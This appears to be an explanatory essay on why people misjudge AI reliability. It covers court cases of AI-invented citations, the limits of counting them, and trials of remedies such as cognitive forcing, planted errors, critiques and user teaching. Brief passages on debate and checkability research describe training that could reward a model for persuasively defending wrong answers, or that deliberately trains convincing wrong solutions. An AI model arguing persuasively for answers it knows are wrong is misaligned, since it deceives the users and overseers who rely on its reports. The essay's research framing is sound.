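*An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (Mitts, 2025) describes a survey of 1,515 people that used questions with known answers. The questions were based on short videos, such as where an object ended up in a version of the shell game. In one part, each person saw an AI model answer one question correctly and another incorrectly. Participants often mistook wrong answers for right ones. When they disagreed with the AI, they sometimes doubted themselves or found reasons why it might be right, partly because they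 expected a machine to remember everything and never get distracted.

In principle, participants could have found these errors by watching closely, so a lack of specialist knowledge doesn't explain why they missed them. But the survey used only nine videos and was meant to improve benchmarks, so it is better evidence that people defer to AI in this way than of how often they do.

Experts can also misjudge how fast AI is improving. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from a panel of AI experts, said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This differs from misjudging reliability, because a forecaster predicts how well the best model will score by a certain date, while a user has to decide whether a particular answer from the model they are using is right. Someone who correctly predicted that models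 would score 90% on a law exam still wouldn't know which answers were wrong.

The same person could underestimate how fast scores will rise and expect a particular kind of failure to disappear sooner than it does. In February 2025, the barrister Matthew Lee knew of only two or three British cases of AI-invented citations and thought that better technology would soon solve the problem. By October 2026, his list had 100 entries (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Some entries are only suspected cases, and the total also depends on how many people use AI and how hard others look for errors. Still, his experience shows that general progress is a poor basis for predicting when a specific fault will end.

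### Why professionals do or don't use AI

Interviews can show why people make choices that a survey only counts. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, some of them practitioners and others researchers who worked closely with practitioners. Practitioners' decisions about AI depended on their professional background, their beliefs about the system, the consequences for themselves, and the effects on others, such as patients and employers.

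Of these influences, only beliefs about the system can be misjudgements of what it can do. A doctor who avoids an excellent tool because she doesn't know who would be liable for its mistakes may understand the tool well. One interviewee, from law, said that people wrongly see AI as neutral and objective. Another said that clinicians who know little about modern machine learning struggle to tell which models are good. Yu and Talwalkar conclude that some professionals may adopt AI because they are overconfident in it.

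People also seemed readier to trust AI when they could easily tell that an answer was wrong. A public health worker gave the example of a spreadsheet formula, which either works or doesn't when you type it in. Someone can believe that a tool makes many mistakes and still be happy to use it where she expects to catch them, so this is consistent with the detection arithmetic, in which a system looks worse when its errors are easy to see. She may be too confident about catching them, since a formula that leaves out the last row of a column still runs and gives a plausible total.

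The same interviewee had asked a model for vaccine analogies suited to different communities. It suggested a soccer game for Latino and Hispanic readers and a bulletproof vest for Black readers. When the interviewee repeated the request later, the model no longer did this. This is an example of how an update can make a user's experience of a model out of date.

The researchers contacted 58 people, whom they found partly by searching for published articles by people describing their experience with AI. Only two of the 16 who took part came from law. The interviews can therefore help identify reasons, but not how common each one is.

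### Errors that anyone can see

ChatGPT's miscount of the letter "r" in "strawberry" did little harm. It probably became famous because it was easy to share and anyone can check it in seconds.

Some errors in legal documents are nearly as obvious, but they can still get through if nobody reads the document. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a New York case in which a brief still contained the line an AI tool had written to introduce its revised version of the text. The lawyer named on the papers had let other people file documents through his account, and he admitted that he had neither prepared nor reviewed at least one of the motions.

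Judges' offices can make the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court's order that misidentified the parties, cited a decision that didn't exist and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the court later said the draft should never have gone on the record. Someone who knew the case could have spotted the wrong parties without looking anything up. In October 2026 an appeals court vacated an injunction in the case and sent the case to another judge.

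### Errors that passed professional review

An invented citation is harder to spot because it follows the same format as a real one. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of such cases, told AFP that no lawyer knows every past case, so checking is the only way to be sure a citation is real. Users may not realise they need to check. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites research in which people confused generating text with searching for it, and someone who thinks a chatbot has already looked up a case has less reason to verify it.

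*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes a brief that a Louisiana lawyer wrote with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. A law clerk checked the first draft and found invented quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, believed it had, and filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven quotations that either weren't in the original decisions or misrepresented them. These may have been left over from the first draft, or Claude may have added them while correcting it. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

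The clerk had therefore shown the lawyer that the tool invented quotations, but the lawyer still trusted it to correct them.

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that in a New York trademark dispute, the defence lawyer found cases through an internet search, put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. The court found that 14 of the 60 cases he cited didn't exist. It later awarded almost $39,000 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the problem.

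If each round of AI review had independently caught half of the invented cases, the first draft would have contained about 112 of them. That is implausible for a brief whose final version cited 60 cases, so the reviews probably caught few or kept missing the same ones.

This lawyer's conduct was worse than a misjudgement, though. His reply to the court's first order also contained a false citation, as did another brief he tried to file. The court found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client. Court records include honest overreliance, carelessness and sometimes dishonesty, which are often hard to tell apart.

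The first famous case, *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in June 2023, followed a similar pattern. Two New York lawyers submitted at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that when their opponents and the court challenged them, the lawyers stood by the decisions and supplied supposed copies, which also came from ChatGPT.

Large firms make these mistakes too. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), relaying The New York Times, reports that the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell admitted to three dozen errors in a filing, some of them clerical. According to Cole, who writes a data newsletter, Deloitte gave an Australian government department a A$439,000 report in 2025 that cited nonexistent academic papers and contained invented quotations from a real judge, whose name it misspelled. Cole also reports that in 2026 EY withdrew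 a report in which 16 of 27 citations were invented, misattributed or broken, and KPMG withdrew one after outsiders could verify only 5 of its 45 citations.

In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from appearing before it for two years because of false citations in submissions she drafted with AI. UA.News' *The ECHR has barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants* reports that, according to the court, even a cursory search of the court's database would have revealed many of the false citations. Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026) reports that some of the real cases she cited contradicted her own argument. Finding that kind of error would require reading the judgment.

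The experiments on fluent and assertive answers help explain why such text seems credible, but a lawyer can look up a citation however credible it seems. In most of these cases, people misjudged whether they needed to check.

### Why warnings may not be enough

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison hoped that publicity about *Mata* would keep many other professionals from making the same mistake. Willison (2025) later called that hope naive. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics guidance and training courses.

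Some lawyers may never hear the warnings, and others may be short of time. A lawyer's own experience with AI may also reassure her. Suppose a tool invents one citation in 20. If she checks the first ten, there is a 60% chance that all ten are real. She may then decide that the warnings don't apply to her tool and stop checking. She won't learn otherwise until an opponent or a judge finds a false citation.

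### What a count of court cases can show

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some cases of alleged but unconfirmed AI use. On 10 October 2026 it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the legal-data company Vaquill. The earlier totals in the table come from the database itself and from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

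| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

*Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) describes research showing that the database grew steadily through the summer of 2026, while the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters. Both could be true, because Charlotin also adds older decisions when he learns of them. The same delay could make the counts for the most recent quarters too low. Even a real fall would be hard to interpret, because lawyers might be checking more, tools might be producing fewer fabrications, or judges might have stopped writing about errors that no longer surprise them.

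The larger difficulty is selection. Write $N$ for the number of filings that contain invented material, $c$ for the chance that someone notices after filing, and $w$ for the chance that a court then writes about it in a decision that reaches the database. The expected number of recorded cases is

$$R = N \times c \times w$$

The database supplies $R$ but not the detection rate $c$. There would have been about 4,400 such filings if half of them ended up in the database, and about 218,000 if only one in a hundred did. Nothing in the database shows which figure is closer to the truth.

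It also leaves out most errors that someone catches before filing. The Louisiana clerk's discovery is public only because the lawyer then filed a second draft with more errors. If he had checked that draft properly, human review would have worked, and nobody outside the firm would have heard of the case.

Selection also affects which errors appear. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 recorded errors. Of these, 53% were invented citations, 26% were misleading descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. It would be natural to conclude that AI tools invent cases twice as often as they misdescribe real ones. But a search can expose an invented case, while a misleading description requires someone to read the decision. If courts recorded 60% of the invented cases and 15% of the misleading descriptions, the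 misleading descriptions would in fact be about twice as common. (The 60% and 15% are made up.)

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. People representing themselves account for 59% of the American entries and 64% of Lee's British list. The British figure includes lawyers acting for themselves. Lawyers working for clients account for 18% of Lee's list. Lee warns that these percentages don't show who makes errors more often. Nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI, and judges may scrutinise the two groups differently.

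The database can't rank AI tools either, partly because the tool is unknown in most entries. The AFP report cites it as a sign that specialised legal tools are more reliable than ordinary chatbots. Vaquill counted about 57 American entries involving lawyers that name ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 35 that name a product sold to lawyers. Equally reliable tools would produce the same numbers if lawyers used GPT models about 1.6 times as often as legal products for this work and courts caught both kinds of tools' errors equally often.

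Tests with a known set of questions avoid this problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found AI legal research tools gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time, though the tools may have improved since. Those rates don't measure how many of the errors lawyers catch.

Law may also look more error-prone than other fields because courts expose mistakes. An opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look for mistakes in a brief, and a judge may then describe them in a public decision. A consultant's report usually has no opponent looking for mistakes. The errors in the Deloitte, EY and KPMG reports became public, but a similar report that stays inside a company could contain just as many without anyone finding out.

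### Judging AI by its best or its worst results

People see AI mostly at its worst in court cases and "strawberry" jokes, and mostly at its best in company announcements. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) suggests that people disagree so much about AI partly because they differ in how much weight they give to each.

Suppose a model scores 20%, 50% and 70% on three tasks, and its successor scores 20%, 65% and 95%. Someone who judges by the worst result sees no progress, while someone who judges by the best sees a 25-point rise to a near-perfect score. The average has risen from 47% to 60%. All three descriptions are accurate, so the two people could disagree about how much the model improved without either getting a fact wrong.

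Coey argues that the right measure depends on the use. The best result matters more when one success is enough and results are easy to check, as with a proof that a computer can verify, while the worst result matters more when a single failure could be catastrophic. For example, a lawyer looking for a new line of argument can discard nine bad suggestions and keep the tenth, but one invented case may ruin a brief.

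Coey also warns that judging a very uneven system by its worst result is less cautious than it sounds. By the time such a system reaches the human level on its weakest task, it will far exceed that level on most others, so anyone who waits until then will recognise its strengths very late. This is a good reason not to use the worst result to estimate what AI can do overall, but it doesn't justify handing over a task at which the system still fails.

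The claim that this habit drives people's opinions is still a commentator's hypothesis. Coey bases it on an impression that the two go together, but opinions could instead drive the habit if people who already doubt AI look for its failures and enthusiasts look for its successes. Lin describes a related divide between people who dismiss language models as mere autocomplete and people who see them as emerging minds. However, these groups disagree about what the systems are, and people on either side could weigh the same test results differently.

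An experiment could test Coey's idea by showing all participants the same full set of results, then asking half of them to explain the best result and the other half the worst. Any difference between the groups' later predictions about new tasks would have to come from what they had focused on, because they would all have seen the same evidence.

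## Trials of ways to make judgements more accurate

To show that a remedy improves judgement, a trial has to measure how often people accept an AI system's right answers as well as how often they accept its wrong ones, because people can avoid every wrong answer by ignoring the system. The gap between the two rates, which equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. A warning that cuts both rates by 20 percentage points leaves the gap unchanged and only makes people more suspicious, while one that cuts only the acceptance of wrong answers improves their judgement.

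Some remedies help people notice errors in the answers they see, and others help them predict which tasks a system will fail. A third kind changes the system so that people can foresee or catch its failures more easily.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI system's suggestion first may never form their own view to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. One design made people decide before they saw the suggestion and then let them change their minds. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

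The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. The researchers simulated the AI and made it pick the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. For comparison, participants also used ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation at once, or worked without AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
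|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. It made no significant difference to accuracy over all the questions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 67% with forcing. With forcing, people therefore seem to have followed good suggestions slightly less often and bad ones much less often, which would mean that they trusted the AI less but also got better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

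Overall accuracy barely changed because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. With forcing, accuracy was 19 points higher on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong and 5 points lower on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If those effects stayed the same, forcing would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. This is a rough estimate, since the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and could be chance.

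Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do better with the designs they trusted and liked less. The benefit also depended on the person. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got both ingredients right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the trial doesn't show that judging first works better than waiting.

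In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested what else might help people who have already judged for themselves. All 400 participants answered each question, saw advice written by GPT-4o, a model that has since been replaced, and answered again. The logic questions came from the entrance test for American law schools, and the advice on them was wrong half the time. Some participants saw the advice unaltered. Others saw it with a reminder to verify it, saw it with highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, or saw only the reasoning, without the answer. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

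| Advice on the logic questions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting mainly lowered trust in right and wrong advice alike. Leaving out the answer did too, though less evenly. Only the reminder improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice by a statistically significant amount, and it was also the least intrusive of the three.

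There are good reasons to be cautious about the reminder. Bo and colleagues made this comparison twelve times, across two tasks and several definitions of reliance, and only this result was statistically significant (p = 0.04). When participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, none of the remedies improved the balance. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every time.

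The other two remedies had clearer drawbacks. When the jar advice left out the answer, people spent nearly twice as long on it, relative to their first attempt. Highlighting made them rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, participants gained more confidence after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice than after doing so correctly, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had judged well. This matters for later work such as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which extends forcing to AI-assisted writing and examines both overreliance and how critically people believe they are thinking.

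### Planting known errors

A reviewer who judges every answer for herself still doesn't know how many errors she misses. One way to find out is to plant known errors among the answers and count how many she catches. Airports test their screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

Suppose an editor plants 20 errors in a long report written by a chatbot. The reviewer finds 12 of them, along with 30 real ones. Her detection rate for planted errors is 60%. If she finds real errors at the same rate, the 30 she found are 60% of the total, so there were about 50 and she has left about 20:

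$$\text{real errors left} = \frac{30}{12/20} - 30 = 20$$

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 could plausibly have a true rate from 39% to 78%, which would leave between 8 and 47 real errors undetected. If she found 120 of 200, the range of undetected errors would narrow to roughly 15 to 27, but few reports have room for 200 planted errors.

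A bigger problem is that planted and real errors often differ in how easy they are to find. The quickest errors to plant are changed dates and reversed signs, which may clash with the surrounding text. A language model's own error often comes with an explanation that supports it. If the reviewer were twice as likely to find a planted error as a real one, her detection rate for real errors would be 30%. There would then have been 100 real errors, and she would have missed 70.

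The estimate can also go wrong when the planted errors and the real ones have a different mix of types. Say the reviewer found 9 of 10 planted false dates and 3 of 10 planted conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. If 18 of the real errors she found were dates and 12 were bad conclusions, she has probably missed 2 dates and 28 conclusions. That makes 30 missed errors, whereas pooling the two types would give an estimate of 20. An editor who knows this can send the conclusions to someone else, so planting errors by type can improve discrimination as well as measure it.

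Reviewers who know about the planted errors may read more carefully than usual, in which case their measured detection rate will overstate how many errors they catch in ordinary work. The method also takes time they could spend on real errors, and someone has to remove the 8 planted errors the reviewer missed.

Real errors that experts have already located are better still. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of long answers about medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts either confirmed that an answer was right or marked where it went wrong. With these notes, researchers can check whether someone who rejects a flawed answer has found the actual flaw. A student might reject a false proof because she dislikes its notation. In most experiments that would count as a success, but it doesn't suggest that she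 will spot the next false proof.

The datasets could also help test whether planted errors are a fair substitute for real ones. The researchers selected flawed answers for some datasets, and for others they asked models to introduce flaws, which experts then checked and sometimes rewrote. A fair comparison would need both kinds of flaw in the same subject, so that a difference in detection didn't just reflect how hard the subject was. Recchia and colleagues also focused on flaws serious enough to make the final answer wrong, so a detection rate from these datasets wouldn't apply to smaller flaws, such as a missing qualification in an otherwise sound summary. Expert notes of this kind are also slow and expensive to produce.

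### Giving reviewers a written critique

A critique points out possible errors so that reviewers don't have to find them all themselves. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Saunders and others in which people checked summaries with the help of critiques written by a model. The reviewers found about 50% more flaws than they did without help.

Critiques that help people find more flaws improve discrimination only if they don't also lead people to reject too much good work. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and critiques raise a reviewer's detection rate from 40% to 60% but her false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%. She catches 2 more errors but rejects 9 more correct answers. A critic can also share the blind spots of the model it is checking, which may be why three rounds of AI review left 14 invented cases in the New York trademark brief.

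In a debate, a second AI system argues against the first, and a person or another model decides which is right. Recchia and colleagues report that judges in several experiments decided more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single system that might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also describe how training a model to win debates could reward it for defending a wrong answer. This could happen if the model recognises the right answer from a pattern it can't put into words and finds a different answer easier to defend. Researchers could use expert notes to check whether the winning side had identified a real flaw or had only been more persuasive.

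### Teaching users where a model fails

If users knew which tasks a model tends to fail, they could avoid giving it those tasks. Mozannar and colleagues designed a short course to teach them this in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021). In each of nine examples, the user either answers or defers to the AI, then sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and two similar examples. The user then writes a sentence describing that kind of case, as a personal rule for when to defer. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), they automated part of this process. Software finds groups of cases where people and the AI perform differently, and a language model describes each group.

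*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reports that the automated lessons helped people classify certain images with an AI's assistance but didn't help them answer exam questions with GPT-3.5. The researchers then tried to work out why.

One possibility was that GPT-3.5's errors had no pattern to teach. A lesson is worth giving only if the kind of task it describes accounts for a good share of the model's errors and the model fails at it often. Stringham and colleagues set the second bar at one failure in three. On a set of school mathematics problems covering 49 skills, GPT-3.5 fell below this standard on five skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o fell below it on only one, which accounted for 11%. (They left out one skill on which accuracy was 0%, although it would have made an easy lesson.)

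So there were patterns to teach, but fewer for the better model. Someone who learned the GPT-4o lesson perfectly would still have had no warning of 89% of the model's errors. Both models are now out of date, and this kind of lesson will cover less if later models make fewer and more scattered errors.

The lessons themselves may have been poor. When Stringham and colleagues compared automatically generated descriptions of a model's failures with the known patterns, those from the 2023 method matched only moderately well. Showing GPT-4o all of a model's failures and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

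The earlier trial may also have missed a benefit because it measured whether people with AI gave more right answers. A person can correctly predict that a model will fail and still not know the answer. Stringham and colleagues therefore repeated the study with 20 people and asked them when they would use the AI. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting its failures.

The average combines very different results across subjects. After the teaching, people's accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but it fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. They seem to have applied some lessons to questions the lessons didn't fit. Participants answered the same questions before and after the teaching, and there was no untaught group to show how much they would have improved just from seeing the questions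 again.

Ordinary users may be harder to teach. After a small pilot with paid online volunteers, the researchers doubted that most of them had understood the task or made an effort, so they recruited doctoral students in language processing and the students' friends instead. The study took each person up to 75 minutes, and few people would spend that long learning about a chatbot, especially if an update could make what they learned wrong within months.

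### Profiles that predict success on new tasks

A list of failures is little help with a task that isn't on it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tries to solve this with 18 scales for rating what a task requires. In *Scales++* (2025), GPT-4o rated each task from 0 to 5 on 16 of these scales, which include logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds.

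A model's record on rated tasks shows how much of each demand it can handle. A separate program, called an assessor, then uses a new task's ratings to predict whether the model will succeed. Suppose a model nearly always succeeds at logical reasoning up to level 4 but often fails at spatial reasoning above level 2. If planning how to load a van rates 2 for logic and 4 for space, the assessor would predict failure, even though most people would find the job easier than a logic exam. This corrects projection directly, because the prediction is based on the model's own record instead of how hard the task is for people.

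A prediction of this kind could make users much better at telling which tasks a model is more likely to complete. For example, a model might complete 50 of 100 tasks 95% of the time and the other 50 only 55% of the time. A user who can't tell them apart and delegates everything would get about 25 failures. If an accurate assessor sorted the tasks for her, she could delegate only the 50 more reliable ones, get 2 or 3 failures, and do the rest herself.

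The scales paper reports that its assessor predicts success well even on new kinds of task and new benchmarks, which is evidence that software can anticipate a model's failures. The highlighting experiment gives reason to doubt that people would act on such predictions, since users who saw accurate information about the model's word probabilities mostly became more suspicious of everything. The ratings could also be wrong. If the model rating the tasks underestimates how much spatial reasoning van loading requires, the assessor will overestimate the chance of success.

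Morris and colleagues propose something simpler, which is to show users a profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses. A developer could publish the profile alongside each model and demonstrate it in tutorials. Deciding which skills to include is hard. Psychologists' lists of cognitive abilities have only ten to twenty main categories, but a user may not know whether a tax question depends on working memory or reasoning. A European list of practical skills is easier to relate to a job, but it has about 14,000 entries.

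Morris and colleagues concede that such information may confuse users and say researchers urgently need to study how to present it, but they do not report a trial. A profile could also mislead people who understand it, because it describes the model, while the product they use may add search, a calculator or an interface that changes what the model can do.

### Models that report their own limits

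Morris and colleagues suggest that developers could design a model to decline tasks it is weak at and recommend a different model, or to do those tasks and attach a warning. Users would then need no training, but the model would have to identify which tasks it is weak at.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. All the models overestimated how many they would solve. Most still tended to give higher estimates to the tasks they went on to solve than to those they failed.

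Overconfidence is easier to correct than a failure to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. If a model's estimated chance of success is 90% on tasks it completes 60% of the time and 70% on tasks it completes 30% of the time, a user with a record of its results can adjust the estimates to match. This adjustment would not help the user tell tasks apart if the estimate were 90% for every task.

In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine programming contracts in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them, which meant accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even.

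Sonnet improved mainly by becoming more cautious, since it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. Caution helped because Sonnet had started out far too optimistic and could already rank the tasks, to some extent, by how likely it was to succeed. The same could be true of a person who relies on AI too much. If she has some idea which answers are doubtful, trusting all of them a little less will mainly lead her to reject the ones she already doubted.

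Working longer on a task did not reliably make the models' estimates more realistic. In a third experiment, the models estimated their chance of success after every step of a software repair. Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

The latest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones have since replaced them. Only the Claude models showed a trend towards more accurate estimates on the single-step tasks, so we can't assume that newer models will solve the problem. The experiments also didn't involve users, who would still have to respond selectively to a model's warnings. Bo and colleagues' participants generally didn't respond selectively to highlighted words.

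### Systems whose failures people can anticipate or catch

Mineault and colleagues argue that developers should also change how systems fail, so that people can anticipate, understand and correct the failures. They propose training models on evidence of how people think as well as on what people write. This evidence could include recordings of people thinking aloud, eye movements, brain activity and the output of mathematical models of human decisions. If a system checked its work as people do, people could generalize more accurately from its performance on one task to its performance on another.

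Studies have found that training models on brain activity can improve their performance on some tasks, but this doesn't show that users can predict the models' failures more accurately. Partial success in making a system more human-like might even make users' predictions worse, since it would encourage people to project human traits onto the system.

Another approach is to train a model to write answers that people can check. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kirchner and others trained one version of a model to give correct solutions to school mathematics problems, another to give convincing wrong ones, and a smaller model to tell them apart. Compared with training for correctness alone, this made the explanations easier to check, but the model got slightly fewer problems right.

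Whether a clearer model is worth some loss of accuracy depends on whether people check its answers. Suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch half of its errors, while a clearer model is wrong 12% of the time and reviewers catch three-quarters. Out of 100 answers, reviewers would miss 5 errors from the first model and 3 from the second. People who accept every answer unread would get 10 errors from the first and 12 from the second.
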